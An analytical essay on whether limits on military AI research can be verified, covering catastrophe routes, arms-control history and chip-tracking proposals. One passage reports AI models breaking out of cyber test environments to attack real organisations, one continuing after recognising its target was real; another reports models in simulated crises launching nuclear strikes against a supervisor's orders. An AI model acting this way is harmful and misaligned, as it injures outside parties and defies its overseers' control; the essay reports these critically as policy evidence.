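# Limiting military AI research that could cause an existential catastrophe: feasibility and verification

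## Which research, which limits, and what it means to verify them

Armed forces have paid for research on artificial intelligence (AI) for most of the field's history. In the 1980s the US Strategic Computing Initiative set out to spend $1 billion over ten years to pursue full machine intelligence, as Maas, Matteucci and Cooke recount in a study of military AI and global catastrophe. Militaries now use AI for logistics, intelligence analysis, targeting, missile defence and cyber operations. Most of this work carries the ordinary dangers of any weapon. Some of it could contribute to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Rival states that wanted to limit the dangerous part by agreement would have to define what they were limiting, and each would need a way to check whether the others complied.

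Military AI research here means research and development that armed forces or intelligence services carry out, fund or are meant to use, wherever it takes place. This includes work done under a defence grant at a university laboratory and a company's adaptation of a commercial chatbot for a general staff. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use a narrower definition, limited to systems that a state's military institutions develop, operate or use. That definition suits finished systems but misses private work that no army has yet taken up. Much AI is dual-use, with both civilian and military applications, and Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, consider the gap between the two unusually small. Their survey of military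 systems includes two command assistants that developers had demonstrated but not yet deployed: Defense Llama, from the US company Scale AI, and ChatBIT, from the Chinese army.

### Routes to catastrophe

The most discussed route is loss of control, in which a military AI pursues a goal that its operators did not intend and they cannot stop it. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the US research organisation RAND, led a team that examined whether an AI could exterminate humanity. As he explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team expected to find no convincing scenario but judged extinction very hard to bring about but possible. The AI would need to aim to cause extinction, control key physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants, persuade people to help it, hide what it was doing, and keep operating after society had collapsed.

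The Existential Risk Observatory thinks this sets the bar too high. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, it argues that the decisive event is the loss of control itself, after which an AI would not need advanced technology and nothing would force it to hurry. The two sides disagree less about killing than about how an AI would gain control. Military research could make gaining control easier, because connecting AI to weapons and command networks supplies one of Vermeer's four conditions in advance.

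Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, attract more public attention, but Maas and colleagues doubt that swarms of them could cause a global catastrophe on their own in the near term. They set the threshold for a global catastrophe at a million deaths, far below the existential level. They start from an estimate that an attack with $100 drones could inflict 100,000 casualties for about $40 million, and find that swarms would probably still be somewhat less cost-effective than existing weapons of mass destruction. They also point to small production runs, citing a 2019 forecast that buyers worldwide would acquire some 2,000 attack drones in a decade. The war in Ukraine has made that forecast obsolete, which weakens the production argument. The comparison with nuclear weapons still holds, because states that want to threaten destruction on that scale already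 have the means.

Maas and colleagues also see the greater danger in nuclear weapons. They describe six ways that AI used in, around or against nuclear forces and their command systems could make escalation more likely. Early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches, according to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), and the United States is now modernising its nuclear command network. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that today's systems are dangerous enough because they could speed up escalation, flood leaders with information and amplify their blind spots, leading a human to order a nuclear strike.

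Others dispute the urgency. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that nuclear applications are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that integration has begun while the safety frameworks for it do not yet exist. These claims are compatible. A low priority today is little evidence of what a military will build in ten years, because that is decided at the research stage.

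Experiments on language models give some support to those who worry. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), every model made nuclear threats. One of Anthropic's Claude models used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, though it never started an all-out nuclear war. In two games OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose a step short of all-out war, and a random-escalation rule in the simulation then escalated it to all-out war. Fujimoto and Benz recount earlier experiments on five and then twelve models, in which some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. A model playing a head of state does a very different job from an early-warning radar, so these results bear mainly on how far leaders could trust a language model's advice in a crisis.

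Whether nuclear war would be an existential catastrophe is a separate dispute. Vermeer's team concluded in Scientific American that even launching all of the world's 12,000-odd warheads would probably leave survivors who could rebuild the species. Even if humanity avoided extinction, though, civilisation might not recover.

The team took engineered disease more seriously. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but a combination of pathogens could probably approach total lethality, and the main obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves. Military research could add to this risk by producing AI that helps to design biological weapons, even if the sponsor never means to use them. People already try to misuse civilian models for biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse and cyber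 operations among the activities that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Attempts are weak evidence of ability, but there is clearer evidence of ability in cyber operations. Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. A cyber weapon would probably cause an existential catastrophe only indirectly, for example through an intrusion into nuclear command.

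Competition between states could make all of these outcomes more likely by leading governments to cut safety work. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents conflicting views on this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches or exceeds people across most valuable tasks. Miles Brundage argues that rivalry already leads companies to skimp on safety and security, and that the consequences grow as the technology advances. Sarah Kreps sees the danger in a long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge one another, and thinks a faster and more transparent race could be safer. James Fearon doubts that AGI would free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, and worries more that it would put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups.

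Kreps's argument depends on transparency, but secret military programmes are the least transparent part of the race. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe a rival can do, so a state might attack to prevent a breakthrough that its rival was not close to making.

### Where in a weapon's life a limit can fall

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre) defines arms control as agreements between states to control the research, development, production, fielding or employment of weapons. Testing belongs on the list too, because states have negotiated separate bans on it. A single laboratory result can fall under all of these stages. In 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, staged five simulated dogfights between an AI system and a human F-16 pilot, and the AI system won all five. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves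 through trial, error and reward.

| Stage | What a limit would stop in the dogfighting case | An agreement that acts at or near this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training software to win simulated air combat | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts access to underlying technology |
| Development | Fitting the software to a fighter aircraft | The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions |
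| Testing | Flying the aircraft in mock combat | The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, on nuclear explosions |
| Deployment | Giving the aircraft to squadrons | New START, which capped US and Russian nuclear warheads until it expired in February 2026 |
| Use | Letting the software fire without a pilot's approval | The 1925 Geneva Protocol, on poison gas |

A ban at the research stage would either prohibit a lot of harmless work or require a test of intention, because reinforcement learning also trains game-playing programs and warehouse robots. A ban on use would prohibit almost nothing harmless, but the software would still exist, and a government could drop the restriction on the first day of a war.

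Limits on deployment or use also assume that a system does little damage while it is still in the laboratory. Events in 2026 weakened that assumption. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described three cases in which Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations. In September it added a fourth in a longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

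All four incidents occurred in exercises that asked a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the case that troubles Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. An internal research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it continued in most re-runs from earlier points in the episode. By the end of July Anthropic had reached two of the first three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

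In July Anthropic leaned towards operational failure as the explanation, because the models had believed they were inside a simulation. By September its researchers had concluded that the models explained away strong evidence to the contrary and showed a reckless willingness to do harm to finish the task. The researchers found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the exercise.

None of this came near a catastrophe, and the company believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented it. It matters for arms control because the harm happened during safety testing, which an agreement limited to deployed weapons would not cover. As is standard for such tests, the models were running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. A military laboratory that builds offensive cyber tools has reason to run similar tests, and secrecy rules could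 keep the victims and other governments from learning of an escape.

### The vocabulary of checking

Verification is the process that parties to an agreement use to judge whether the others comply. It rarely yields certainty, so after collecting evidence, a government has to decide whether the remaining doubt is tolerable, given how much a violation would harm it.

Some of the evidence comes from national technical means, which a state uses to monitor another from outside without its help, such as satellites and signals intelligence. Lamberth and Scharre note that the SALT I, SALT II and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on such monitoring. It suited those treaties because missile silos and large radars stand in the open. Inspection, in which people or instruments enter a site by agreement, suits activities that can be hidden indoors. Both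 the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention provide for it.

Routine inspections take place at declared sites, which are those a party has reported under the agreement. A state could comply at every declared laboratory and run the forbidden programme at an undeclared site, so inspectors also need intelligence about the rest of the country.

A good inspection measures something physical that both sides accept as decisive. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart with equipment that detected the different patterns of neutrons their warheads emitted. No comparable instrument exists for AI. Researchers who study the internal workings of AI models cannot yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept about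 what a model will do. An agreement could avoid this problem by regulating what goes into building a model instead of what the model does.

### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, consists largely of a very long list of numbers. Developers train it by running it on chips over huge quantities of text, images or other data, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the results. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions or carry out tasks. The process requires chips, data, algorithms and people, and outsiders can observe some of these far more easily than others.

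Chips are the most visible input to AI research because they are physical objects and the equipment for making the best ones comes from a few countries. "Compute" means both the specialised chips and the calculations done on them. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute used to train leading models grew ten-billionfold between 2010 and 2022, and that training runs already used thousands of chips for weeks at a time. It is hard to gather that many chips unnoticed, so many proposals rely on compute thresholds, which are limits set by the number of training operations.

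Two facts work against this. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. For one standard test of image recognition, the compute needed halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021, a roughly four-thousandfold fall. A finished model also needs much less compute to run than it took to train, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it, as happened when Meta's LLaMA model leaked online.

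The other inputs are harder to track. Data can be copied perfectly and kept on ordinary storage, and a military's most useful data, such as sonar recordings or radar tracks, is secret anyway. An algorithm may be a few pages of code or an idea in someone's head. People are easier to track, because researchers have employers, travel to conferences and publish. If all of a country's specialists in a field stopped publishing and attending conferences, a rival might notice, though it would not learn what they were working on. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect governments to consider publication blackouts and travel restrictions for AI researchers in general. Such rules would make even this silence a weaker sign of military work, because it would extend to civilian scientists.

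### When states accept limits

Lamberth and Scharre reviewed more than a century of attempts at arms control and explain the results by desirability and feasibility. The desirability of controlling a weapon depends on how its military value compares with its perceived horribleness, which includes cruelty to soldiers, harm to civilians and the power to destabilise relations between states. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet most states have renounced chemical weapons while nuclear disarmament remains out of reach, because nuclear weapons have greater military value. They conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially useful, which is discouraging for AI.

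Whether a limit is feasible depends partly on how clearly it is defined. Before the First World War, states had outlawed poison gas released from projectiles, but Germany's first large chlorine attack used canisters, which that wording did not cover. Feasibility also depends on whether states can control their own forces well enough to comply. Germany and Britain at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War, until German crews strayed off course in August 1940 and hit central London by mistake. The parties must also be able to verify compliance, and an agreement is more likely to succeed if it needs fewer countries. All of these conditions rest on reciprocity, because states mostly keep to limits for fear that others will respond to a violation in kind, and others can respond only if they discover the violation.

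Military AI meets few of the conditions that make arms control feasible. Many armed forces expect it to be decisive, nobody has defined it precisely, and many countries and companies work on it. Lamberth and Scharre therefore regard a total ban as unworkable, but they think states could prohibit some applications if the terms were clear and verifiable.

Existential risk changes the desirability test in a way their history does not cover. Gas and bombs mainly threaten the enemy, but an AI that escapes control also threatens the state that built it. A government convinced of this danger would have a selfish reason to accept limits, while one that sided with the sceptics would see only a lost advantage. The disputes about the routes to catastrophe therefore directly affect what states are willing to sign.

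### Four positions

Some argue that limits on military AI cannot be verified, because military and civilian work look too much alike and AI is spreading too widely through armies and economies. Others reply that large-scale development depends on hardware visible enough to limit and check. A third group would leave research alone and restrict particular uses, building on steps such as November 2024's, when China and the United States publicly agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons (Scharre and Depp). A fourth group would have states rely on deterrence or on staying ahead of rivals.

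The disagreements are about whether the danger arises during research or only when the technology is used, whether a hidden programme would be discovered in time, whether a state can open a military computing site to inspection without exposing its secrets, and whether rivals would be safer with an imperfect agreement than with none.

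## The case that limits on military AI cannot be verified

Almost every technology that armed forces use also has civilian uses, yet states have limited many of these technologies by treaty. Anyone who thinks AI can't be controlled therefore has to explain how it differs from warships, rockets and nuclear reactors. In the most developed explanation, *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that some dual-use technologies leave room for agreement while others almost rule it out, and they expect AI to fall in the second group.

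Vaynman and Volpe start from the transparency-security trade-off. An agreement has to give each side enough information to catch cheating, but the access that reveals cheating can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in war. They try to explain why this trade-off is mild for some technologies and severe for others. They accept Lamberth and Scharre's point that a weapon's usefulness matters, but add that talks also fail over costly or destabilising weapons that both sides would be better off without.

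### Telling uses apart and keeping secrets

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes:

- **Physical properties.** A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no freighter carries. A sample of a pathogen looks the same whether its owner wants a vaccine or a weapon.
- **Development path.** Shipyards built warships to special designs and mass-produced merchant ships by simpler methods. A chemical plant can make pesticides or poison gas with much the same equipment.
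- **Deployment patterns.** A rocket in an underground silo is almost certainly a missile.
- **Speed of conversion.** If turning a civilian product into a weapon takes a long time, other states have a chance to notice.

They weigh the four by judgement and give each technology a high or low score. States need to monitor a low-scoring technology more closely, through better intelligence or more intrusive inspections. Whether they can safely let the inspectors in depends instead on integration.

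Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe give it two attributes, adapted from economists' work on inventions such as the steam engine. Pervasiveness is the range of tasks the technology performs. Marginal cost is the cost of making and fielding one more unit, which matters because a technology spreads more widely when each unit is cheap.

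High integration makes inspection dangerous. An inspector examining one type of drone may find a weakness that other drones share. Common equipment is also often kept near other equipment, which the inspector will see too. Even a visit to a civilian factory can reveal how much a country could produce in wartime and which buildings an enemy should bomb first. Inspections can also expose companies' trade secrets, although the theory assumes that governments care most about military secrets.

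The two dimensions combine into four predictions. The number of historical episodes that fall into each cell is in brackets.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High distinguishability** | Best prospects: neither detection nor secrecy is much of an obstacle (2) | Modest prospects: states protect their secrets by monitoring from outside or restricting inspections (16) |
| **Low distinguishability** | Modest prospects: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them, and they keep the agreement narrow (6) | The "dead zone": states need intrusive inspections and cannot tolerate them (5) |

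### The record of 24 technologies

To test the predictions, Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology that modern states have used as a weapon or a platform for weapons. They compared existing lists of military technologies and checked the result against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. This produced 24 technologies, five of which changed so much that they count as two episodes each, making 29 episodes in all. For each episode, they scored the technology on both dimensions, then looked at treaties, failed talks and internal government debates for signs that problems with detection or secrecy had hindered agreement.

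The largest group consists of conventional weapons that are easy to recognise but used everywhere. States limited many of these without allowing close inspection. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the tonnage of warships without any inspections, because intelligence services could see what shipyards were building. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe provided for inspections but restricted when and where they could take place.

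The dead zone contains cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Of these, only biotechnology led to a new arms control treaty, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The convention has no verification system, and other states struggled to detect the Soviet Union's violations of it.

The scores alone would not prove much, because a treaty's success depends on many things besides technology. The histories of particular negotiations are better evidence, since they can show whether governments ran into the problems the theory describes.

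### Long-range rockets

Early space launchers were adapted from missiles. The Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit in October 1957 on a modified R-7 intercontinental missile, and the United States launched early Mercury capsules on modified Atlas missiles. By December 1962 US intelligence had identified the main facilities of the Soviet space programme but could not separate them from the missile programme, because the two programmes shared boosters and launch sites.

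In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of strategic missiles, bombers and missile defences. Space launches could continue, but a country might stockpile civilian boosters and later convert them into missiles, so the plan required heavy monitoring. Each side would declare the factories that made missiles and space boosters, announce its production plans and state the purpose of every booster. It would also give notice of each launch and let observers inspect the rocket beforehand. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and the talks failed.

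By the early 1970s, space launchers and missiles had diverged in design and use. Space launchers became larger, still burned liquid fuel, and spent days on open pads at well-known sites. Missiles had to survive an attack and launch at short notice, so armed forces moved them into hardened silos and later onto mobile launchers, and came to prefer solid fuel. A 1971 US intelligence estimate easily distinguished the two. In the SALT I and SALT II talks, the United States stopped demanding inspections. Later treaties brought inspections back, but only for missiles and other military equipment, not for civilian space launchers.

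Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change had little to do with better spy satellites. That seems too strong. A silo is a useful sign only to a government that can photograph it, and they acknowledge that the differences became easier to see as satellites improved.

The 1964 episode also fits the theory only partly. Under the theory, inspection should have been tolerable because long-range rockets were a niche technology at the time. But US officials privately concluded that inspecting the production of re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, could expose American secrets and was not in the US interest. The United States might have rejected its own plan if Moscow had accepted it.

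### Anti-satellite weapons

Satellites in the 1960s, by contrast, had only a few uses, and a satellite's orbit and radio signals usually revealed its purpose. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but has no provisions for verification. US officials believed that their own intelligence would detect any violation large enough to matter, and they saw little reason for anyone to cheat because missiles could deliver warheads more cheaply.

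During the 1970s engineers built spacecraft that could manoeuvre and dock with one another. A craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also approach to disable it. Armed forces began to depend on satellites for navigation, reconnaissance and targeting, and businesses began using them too. Both superpowers saw that an anti-satellite arms race would be dangerous, but three attempts to prevent one failed.

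The Carter administration opened talks in 1978 with the official aim of a verifiable ban on anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban. The Americans refused because they regarded the Shuttle as civilian, but they could not find a way to prove that it would never attack a satellite. The Americans in turn feared that the Soviet Union would hide weapons on its own satellites. The talks stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended the thaw between the two countries. The same governments were still able to sign SALT II, which limited missiles, in June of that year.

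In the early 1980s the Soviet Union made a series of new proposals, including draft treaties at the United Nations. Washington turned them down, with Secretary of State George Shultz citing verification. In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration argued that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify because spacecraft built for other purposes could also attack satellites. It added that opening American spacecraft to Soviet inspectors could create "an unacceptable risk" to secret information and harm civilian uses of space.

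Talks resumed in the late 1980s and failed on the same point. US officials said a ban would need on-site inspection, but they would not accept the risks of inspection themselves. Around the same time, the superpowers accepted elaborate inspections under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the 1991 START treaty, so a general refusal to admit inspectors cannot explain the failure.

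This is the best evidence for the theory, because the documents show both problems blocking an agreement at once. But governments do not always give their real reasons. The United States successfully tested an anti-satellite weapon in 1985, and an administration that wants to keep a weapon has a motive to call a ban unverifiable. This objection is weaker for the Carter talks, because that administration had made a ban its official policy.

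### Why nuclear plants accepted inspectors

If verification depended only on distinguishing civilian from military uses, it should have been hopeless for nuclear power. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a fast chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise this share to between 3% and 5% for most power stations, and the same plant can continue enriching the uranium until it is suitable for a bomb. The CIA judged in 1957 that a country with a sizeable civilian programme would need relatively little extra investment to begin work on weapons. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty nevertheless opened civilian plants to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

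Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the isolation of nuclear technology. Reactors and enrichment plants have few uses, are expensive, and are separate from other industries and military forces, so inspectors can learn how close a country is to a bomb but very little about its tanks, aircraft or ordinary bases. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they raised no wider military objection. They also thought the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack a nuclear programme if it could see that the programme was peaceful.

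Two details of this history matter for AI. First, a US official observed in 1967 that governments could often locate nuclear facilities from outside but usually needed inspections to learn what went on in them. Large data centres present much the same problem. Second, inspectors did not always need to see everything. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chair of the US Atomic Energy Commission, described how they could monitor a centrifuge plant, which enriches uranium by spinning it, from the perimeter of its buildings. They would measure the electricity and uranium that went in and the enriched and waste uranium that came out.

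However, the treaty had a serious gap because inspectors concentrated on declared plants. Iraq's secret weapons programme came to light only in the early 1990s. States then agreed on the 1997 Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors stronger powers to look for hidden nuclear work.

### From the theory to AI

AI is not one of the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe turn to it only in their conclusion, where they predict that attempts to control it "will face insurmountable challenges". Their reasoning has five steps:

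1. Military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones, because any sign of their purpose lies deep in the code.
2. Even if distinctive military uses emerge, an inspector could confirm the difference only by examining how a system works inside.
3. AI will spread throughout armed forces and economies, because it improves so many other technologies.
4. Examining one system could therefore expose other weapons or commercial products, so states will refuse the access.
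5. A limit without that access is impossible to verify, and a limit with it is unacceptable.

They do not think time will solve the problem, because the conflict between detection and secrecy will remain even if uncertainty about AI fades and rivals become more equal. They suggest states might do better to manage behaviour than to limit capabilities.

This argument is strong for software. Simmons-Edler and colleagues see only a narrow gap between military and civilian AI, which supports the first step. The fourth step may even be understated, because an inspector with full access could copy the model, whereas visiting an enrichment plant does not give a nuclear inspector a working copy of it.

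The word "insurmountable" is harder to defend. Elsewhere in the study, Vaynman and Volpe say that technology constrains agreements without determining them, and they assume that all other influences stay equal. These premises support a prediction that agreements on AI will be unusually difficult, but they leave open whether political change could make one possible.

### Does it hold for data centres?

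The argument is about code, but training a frontier model also requires a data centre full of chips. A data centre still does badly on the same four attributes. It may be large and conspicuous, but observers cannot tell from its size whether the customer is military or civilian. Both kinds of developer can use the same chips, and an operator can switch from one job to the other by loading a different program, so a data centre can probably be converted to military use faster than an enrichment plant can.

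The Allies faced a similar problem in Germany after the First World War. Many of the country's 7,000 factories could produce both military and civilian goods. Inspectors had orders to separate general machinery from weapons machinery, but many machines could do either job. The firm Rheinmetall made artillery under cover of railway work. Inspectors had to return repeatedly and without warning, and Germany tolerated this because it had lost the war.

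Data centres could compare better on integration. One that serves thousands of customers is highly integrated, and inspectors might learn something about all those customers. A site that a developer uses only for its largest training runs is more like an enrichment plant, because it has one main task and is enormously expensive. If states confined the largest runs to such sites, the technology's military and civilian uses would be hard to distinguish, but it would be fairly isolated, as nuclear power was. The resulting model would still spread into many military and civilian systems, so inspectors would have to measure activity at the site, as Seaborg proposed for centrifuges, without examining the model.

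An agreement could also avoid the question of military purpose by applying a compute threshold to every developer. Inspectors would then have to establish how much computation had taken place, but not whom it was for. Civilian industry would have to accept the limit too. The Soviet Union asked for something similar when it tried to include the Space Shuttle in the anti-satellite ban, and the United States refused to restrict a civilian programme. The case for a common limit is stronger for AI, since a model that escapes control is dangerous whoever trained it. But the economic loss could also be far larger than that from giving up some uses of a shuttle.

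### Does it cover compute at all?

Vaynman and Volpe exclude from their test anything that can only be a component of a weapon, such as a microprocessor. They also exclude means of production and technologies that only improve other weapons. The last rule seems to exclude most AI too, since they describe it as an enabling technology for many other capabilities. Their forecast therefore extends the theory to a kind of technology they deliberately left out of the test.

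Vaynman and Volpe give a rough score to some of the excluded technologies. Semiconductors and high-performance computers both score as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which would put them in the dead zone. But Vaynman and Volpe do not count the absence of treaties on them as support for the theory, because states had little to gain from restraint and had never seriously considered it. This is fair, and it means the historical record provides little evidence about whether a limit on compute could work. Fear of a catastrophe could now make restraint worthwhile.

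There is also a good argument for including compute after all. The study treats producing enriched uranium and plutonium as part of nuclear weapons technology, because no bomb can work without such material. A frontier model depends on compute in a similar way. The comparison is imperfect, because chips have far more uses than enriched uranium. But nuclear arms control has often worked by monitoring production, and the same approach is at least conceivable for AI.

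### How independent is the evidence?

Vaynman and Volpe treat five of the 29 episodes as neutral and none as evidence against the theory. The absence of any contrary cases raises the question of whether what happened in the negotiations influenced how they scored each technology.

The measure of how hard it is to tell military from civilian uses is not fully separate from the outcomes it is meant to explain. Coders were told to note whether people at the time worried about telling these uses apart, but the theory is also supposed to predict such worries. For instance, the Reagan administration's 1984 report is used both to help show that space technology was hard to distinguish and as evidence that this difficulty blocked a treaty.

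The scoring of chemical and biological technology is more troubling. Both are scored as hard to distinguish, little used by armed forces as weapons, and widespread in the civilian economy. The theory alone does not determine which cell this combination belongs in. Vaynman and Volpe studied the debates over the treaties before placing biotechnology in the dead zone and chemicals outside it. Their placement fits the fact that only the chemical treaty has a verification system, but it explains that fact after the event rather than predicting it.

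They also treat missing agreements inconsistently. No state seems to have proposed a treaty on ordinary motor vehicles, which armed groups convert by mounting guns on pickup trucks, yet the absence of one counts as strong support. The absence of a treaty on early rifles counts as neutral because states had little reason to want one, which is sensible reasoning that should apply to pickup trucks too.

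This leaves little basis for certainty about the dead zone. The motor vehicle case provides almost no evidence, and biotechnology did get a treaty, though a bad one. The United States consistently opposed Russian proposals for a treaty on cyber weapons, but the case study does not show that verification was the reason. The account of drones after 2006 contains no record of negotiators weighing detection against secrecy. Space is the only case with both a clear failure and detailed evidence of why it happened. It shows that the mechanism is real, but one case cannot show that every agreement in the dead zone will fail.

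### Can a technology leave the dead zone?

No technology in the study had moved out of the dead zone by 2020. Five technologies changed category, and three of them (biotechnology, drones and space) moved into the dead zone. The other two were rockets and the rifle. Rockets, the obvious source of hope, were never in the dead zone, because they were isolated even when they were hard to distinguish. They later became easy to distinguish and stayed isolated. The rifle became easier to recognise as armies adopted it on a large scale.

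Military and civilian versions of a technology usually became harder to tell apart because the technology succeeded commercially. Drones were almost entirely military until the US aviation regulator began to license commercial ones in 2006. Cheap civilian models then became common, and armed forces borrowed from them. Military and civilian rockets became easier to tell apart, but this may be reversible. China's missile and space programmes have closer ties than the American and Soviet ones did, and Iran has used both solid fuel and mobile launchers for satellites.

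Military rockets also became distinguishable from space launchers for reasons unrelated to arms control. Armed forces wanted missiles that could survive an attack, and the resulting designs looked unlike space launchers. Military AI might diverge from civilian AI in a similar way, for example if armies needed special chips for use in the field. That would help inspectors recognise finished weapons, but it would do little to reveal the purpose of a large training run on ordinary chips.

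Deliberate policy has sometimes made military and civilian work easier to tell apart. When the United States gave the Moon landings to NASA, a civilian agency, most of its space exploration took place in public, and the Soviet Union could more easily distinguish it from military work. Governments could similarly require armed forces to train their largest models at separate, declared sites. They would lose some of the savings from sharing commercial data centres, and they would have to act before military and civilian computing became too entangled to separate. Armies that adapt commercial models and rent commercial computing are making that separation harder.

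## The case that large-scale AI development can be limited and checked

Supporters of verifiable limits answer Vaynman and Volpe by proposing one compute threshold for every developer, so that no one has to tell military AI from civilian AI. They would enforce the threshold by tracking chips.

The approach covers only large models. These would include a general-purpose model that a defence ministry trained for its planners, but not the much smaller programs that fly a drone or pick out a target.

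### Why supporters start with chips

Chips are the most visible input to AI research, and they are also hard to replace. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues argued that specialised chips do AI calculations so much better than other hardware that a developer cannot easily do without them.

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe several bottlenecks in the supply chain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for manufacturing the most advanced processors. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate production of the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could count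 chips at any of these points. They could also tell AI chips from phone chips made on similar production lines, because AI chips have far more of this memory and have special circuits for neural network arithmetic. China is developing its own supply chain, but Scher and colleagues still think monitoring production is feasible.

Large collections of chips are also conspicuous because they use so much electricity. An Nvidia H100, the chip usually used as the unit of computing power, draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city.

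### A forecast of five years

Harack and colleagues tested whether states could verify rules on AI under four assumptions that make the job harder:

1. Developers can train a large model across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors have to check small sites too.
2. Algorithms improve quickly, so the same chips produce much more capable models.
3. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
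4. Future treaties may have to govern even those secret uses in detail, so the checks must not expose secrets.

The last two assumptions make the study useful for military AI. Much of the optimism about verification concerns commercial data centres, whose owners mainly want to protect trade secrets.

The researchers then rated six kinds of agreement. They judged that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could do so after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expected only limited verification even then. The data-centre forecast depends on building simple monitoring hardware inside data centres and a separate data centre that both sides trust to check computations without revealing their contents.

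This estimate is expert judgement, and the five years start only when serious effort begins. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, recommends that government and industry form a consortium to build prototypes, hardware testbeds and one fully verifiable data centre, and that DARPA and the National Science Foundation start research programmes on verification. If these steps have yet to be taken, most of the five years probably lie ahead.

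### Counting the chips

An agreement would begin with a count of AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to do this. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none were removed. Alternatively, each chip could reveal its rough location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in its reply shows how far away it is. The owner would not have to admit inspectors, but a state that extracted the chip's secret key could make it appear to be elsewhere.

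Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. If developers can spread a training run across many sites, a state could assemble a large hidden computing capacity from buildings that attract no attention, but the chips would all have passed through the same few factories.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would turn the census into a permanent register. Each country would list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of its chips and update the list at least every 90 days. It would announce any transfer two weeks ahead, and inspectors could watch the move. A broken chip would stay on the register until officials had certified its destruction, since someone might otherwise repair it and use it elsewhere.

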